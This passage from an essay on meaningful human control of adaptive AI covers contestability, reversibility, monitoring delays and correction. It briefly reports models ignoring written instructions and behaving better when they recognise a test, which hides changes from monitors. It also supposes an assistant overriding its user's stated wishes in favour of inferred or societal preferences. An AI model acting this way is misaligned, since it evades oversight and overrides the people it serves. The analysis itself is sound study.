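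After an objection, Kuilman and colleagues expect designers to look for the fault in three elements of the system, which they call context, telos and saliency. They give the example of sexist hiring software, where any of the three could be at fault. The details in the table are invented.

| Element | Possible fault | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the data and circumstances | Nearly all the past applications came from men. | Collect more suitable data. |
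| Telos: the goal | The software looks for people who resemble current staff. | Choose a goal that also values variety. |
| Saliency: the patterns the system picks up | The software counts career breaks heavily against applicants. | Use a different kind of model. |

It is important to diagnose why hiring software is unfair, because better data would achieve little if the goal was still to find people like the current staff. Kuilman and colleagues do not want to automate this diagnosis, since software might overlook something relevant here too. They also want designers to document conflicts between people's reasons, so that whoever takes over the system later knows why it works as it does. Designers may sometimes have to admit that no solution accommodates everyone's reasons. For example, people who disagree about whether it is fair to hire on merit will also disagree about whether the corrected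 software is fair.

The proposal is plausible because people affected by a system's decisions often know things that its designers do not. But Kuilman and colleagues report no trial of it, so it is unclear how many missing reasons people's objections would reveal, or how soon.

### Assistants that may know better

People find it harder to object when a system is supposed to know what they really want. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents that manage a person's affairs, for example by booking travel or negotiating contracts. They call their description of these assistants speculative, but companies have since begun to sell agents that do some of this work.

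One difficulty is deciding what duties an assistant has. An assistant negotiating a job for its user might greedily accept a post that pays well but offers no long-term prospects. If everyone's assistant is greedy, everyone may end up worse off, but an assistant that considers the general good could lose out to a greedy one.

Designers must also choose whether a system follows a user's present wishes or what she would want with more time and knowledge. Kuilman and colleagues call the second option idealisation. It may produce better decisions, but it makes mistakes harder to recognise. Suppose an assistant cancels a woman's weekly dinner with a friend. If it is only meant to follow her stated wishes, she knows at once that it has made a mistake. If it is meant to infer what she would want on reflection, she may suppose that it has noticed something about the friendship that she has missed,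 and so she might accept a bad decision.

A further choice is how far the assistant should serve its user rather than a group or society. For example, it might leave flights out of a user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. Kuilman and colleagues point out that such an assistant might be under meaningful human control but not under the user's control.

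Kuilman and colleagues also expect users to differ in how well they can understand an assistant and intervene. A standard of control that suits confident users could leave others with less control than before. Someone who refuses to share personal data might get poor service, and might still suffer if everyone else begins to rely on assistants. They conclude that designers cannot yet turn the four properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues into clear requirements for these products. Control may still be possible, since companies could settle many of the open questions by giving an assistant a narrower task. But as long as an assistant follows idealised wishes, its user may not know when to correct it.

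### Harm before the correction

In a footnote, van de Poel explains that he wants a system's changes to be reversible, but does not require all its consequences to be, because that would be unrealistic. The newspaper can restore last year's program and apologise to its readers, but a hospital cannot bring back a patient who died because a program rated the case less urgent than it was.

Monitoring cannot always prevent such deaths, because it takes time to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the hospital's program overlooks 1% of serious cases at first, and then an adaptation raises the rate to 2%. In the next 1,000 serious cases, it will overlook about 20 patients instead of 10. Staff cannot conclude much from the first few extra mistakes, since even the original version would overlook 16 or more patients in 1,000 about 5% of the time. By the time they have clear evidence, about ten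 additional patients may have missed urgent care because of the change. This optimistically assumes that staff learn of every mistake.

Correction therefore works best where individual mistakes are small or repairable. Van de Poel treats the introduction of AI as a social experiment, and he wants rules and institutions that make the experiment responsible. The hospital could, for instance, try the program on one ward while doctors check every result. Van de Poel also says people should be willing to accept some risks. This view is easier to defend when the people who bear the risks also benefit and have agreed to them.

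Society may also have changed too much to go back. Kuilman discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know, they depend on it so heavily that it is very hard to change. If the hospital dismissed its triage nurses after installing the program, it could restore last year's version in an afternoon but would have nobody to do the work by hand.

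To weaken this dependence, Kuilman recommends open standards like those that let people switch e-mail providers and still write to everyone else. But if e-mail itself turned out to be harmful, switching providers would not help, and society has no "undo button" for it. Kuilman therefore also suggests limiting how many people may use a platform, but concedes that some harms appear only at scale, so such a limit might delay their discovery.

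### Rules that a system cannot change

Van de Poel wants engineers to build the meta-values into a system as hard constraints that it cannot lose as it changes. In a conventional program, they can do this fairly easily by writing a rule in a part that the rest of the program cannot alter. It is much harder in a trained model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts together. A written instruction is not an adequate substitute, since Mythos 5 sometimes did not follow one.

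Engineers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the safeguards outside the model. They could store old versions on a computer that the system cannot reach and allow only people to replace one version with another. People could then restore an earlier version even if the model did not follow instructions.

Stored versions of a model cannot easily guarantee transparency, because they help people find out when its behaviour changed but not necessarily why. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test, as the newer Claude models may do, could also hide the change from the people monitoring it.

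An older version of a system may never have had the value that a company hopes to restore by going back to it. In the hacking tests, GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because of practical obstacles, so going back to it from GPT-6 Astra might not restore any concern for outsiders.

### People who cannot object

Contestability helps only if somebody objects. A civilian killed by a drone cannot object, and a job applicant who never hears back may not know that software ranked her low because of a career break. Even people who know about a decision may not think to question it. Kuilman recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal of 2020, in which the authorities had unjustly classified parents as fraudsters, partly because of a racially discriminatory algorithm. One woman kept saying she was stupid and it was her own fault. A complaints procedure would have done little for her, because she did not believe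 the system could be wrong.

Other people can object on a victim's behalf. Relatives, journalists and trade unions may notice a pattern that no single victim can see, and an inspector doesn't have to wait for a complaint to compare how a system treats different groups. Kuilman also wants designers to take more responsibility for the effects of what they release, perhaps for a fixed period, as with copyright protection. This would give the people who know the system best a reason to look for harm, and it also fits the tracing condition.

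### Judging that a change was for the worse

All of these measures depend on people who can tell a bad change from a good one. Suppose the newspaper's editors notice that the program now recommends fewer articles that support one of the parties. The program may have lost the balance they wanted, or the party may have collapsed, leaving fewer such articles worth reading. The stored versions will show that something changed, but the editors have to judge whether the change was bad.

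The tracking condition therefore also applies to the process of correction. That process must respond to the relevant moral reasons, so that people restore an old version when they have good reason to and otherwise leave the system alone. If the editors restored one whenever an advertiser complained, the program would be reversible but would still follow the wrong reasons. Van de Poel applies meaningful human control to a system's development, but does not work out what tracking would require there.

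Objections are also a fallible guide to these reasons. Kuilman and colleagues acknowledge that design usually reflects what a group of stakeholders thinks is relevant, which may differ from what is actually relevant. For example, residents might demand that a city's camera car report homeless people's tents. The city would then know what they want, but would still have to decide whether that was a good reason to change the system.

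Both proposals have the advantage that people do the judging at this level. People have moral understanding and usually have time to use it, so even a critic who thinks that machines can never understand moral reasons could accept this arrangement. But people can judge only what comes to their attention, and someone must choose what to monitor. Editors who measured only political balance would not see that the program had started recommending extreme diets to teenagers with eating disorders, and the teenagers might not complain, since they would be clicking on the recommendations themselves.

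Whether such a system meets the tracking condition also depends on the period over which we judge it. Over several years, the hospital's program and staff together might respond well to patients' needs, because the staff correct the program whenever it gets worse. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the reasons "relevant in the circumstances", which suggests judging it case by case. On that reading, the system did not meet the condition for the patients it overlooked before the correction, even if it treated later patients correctly.
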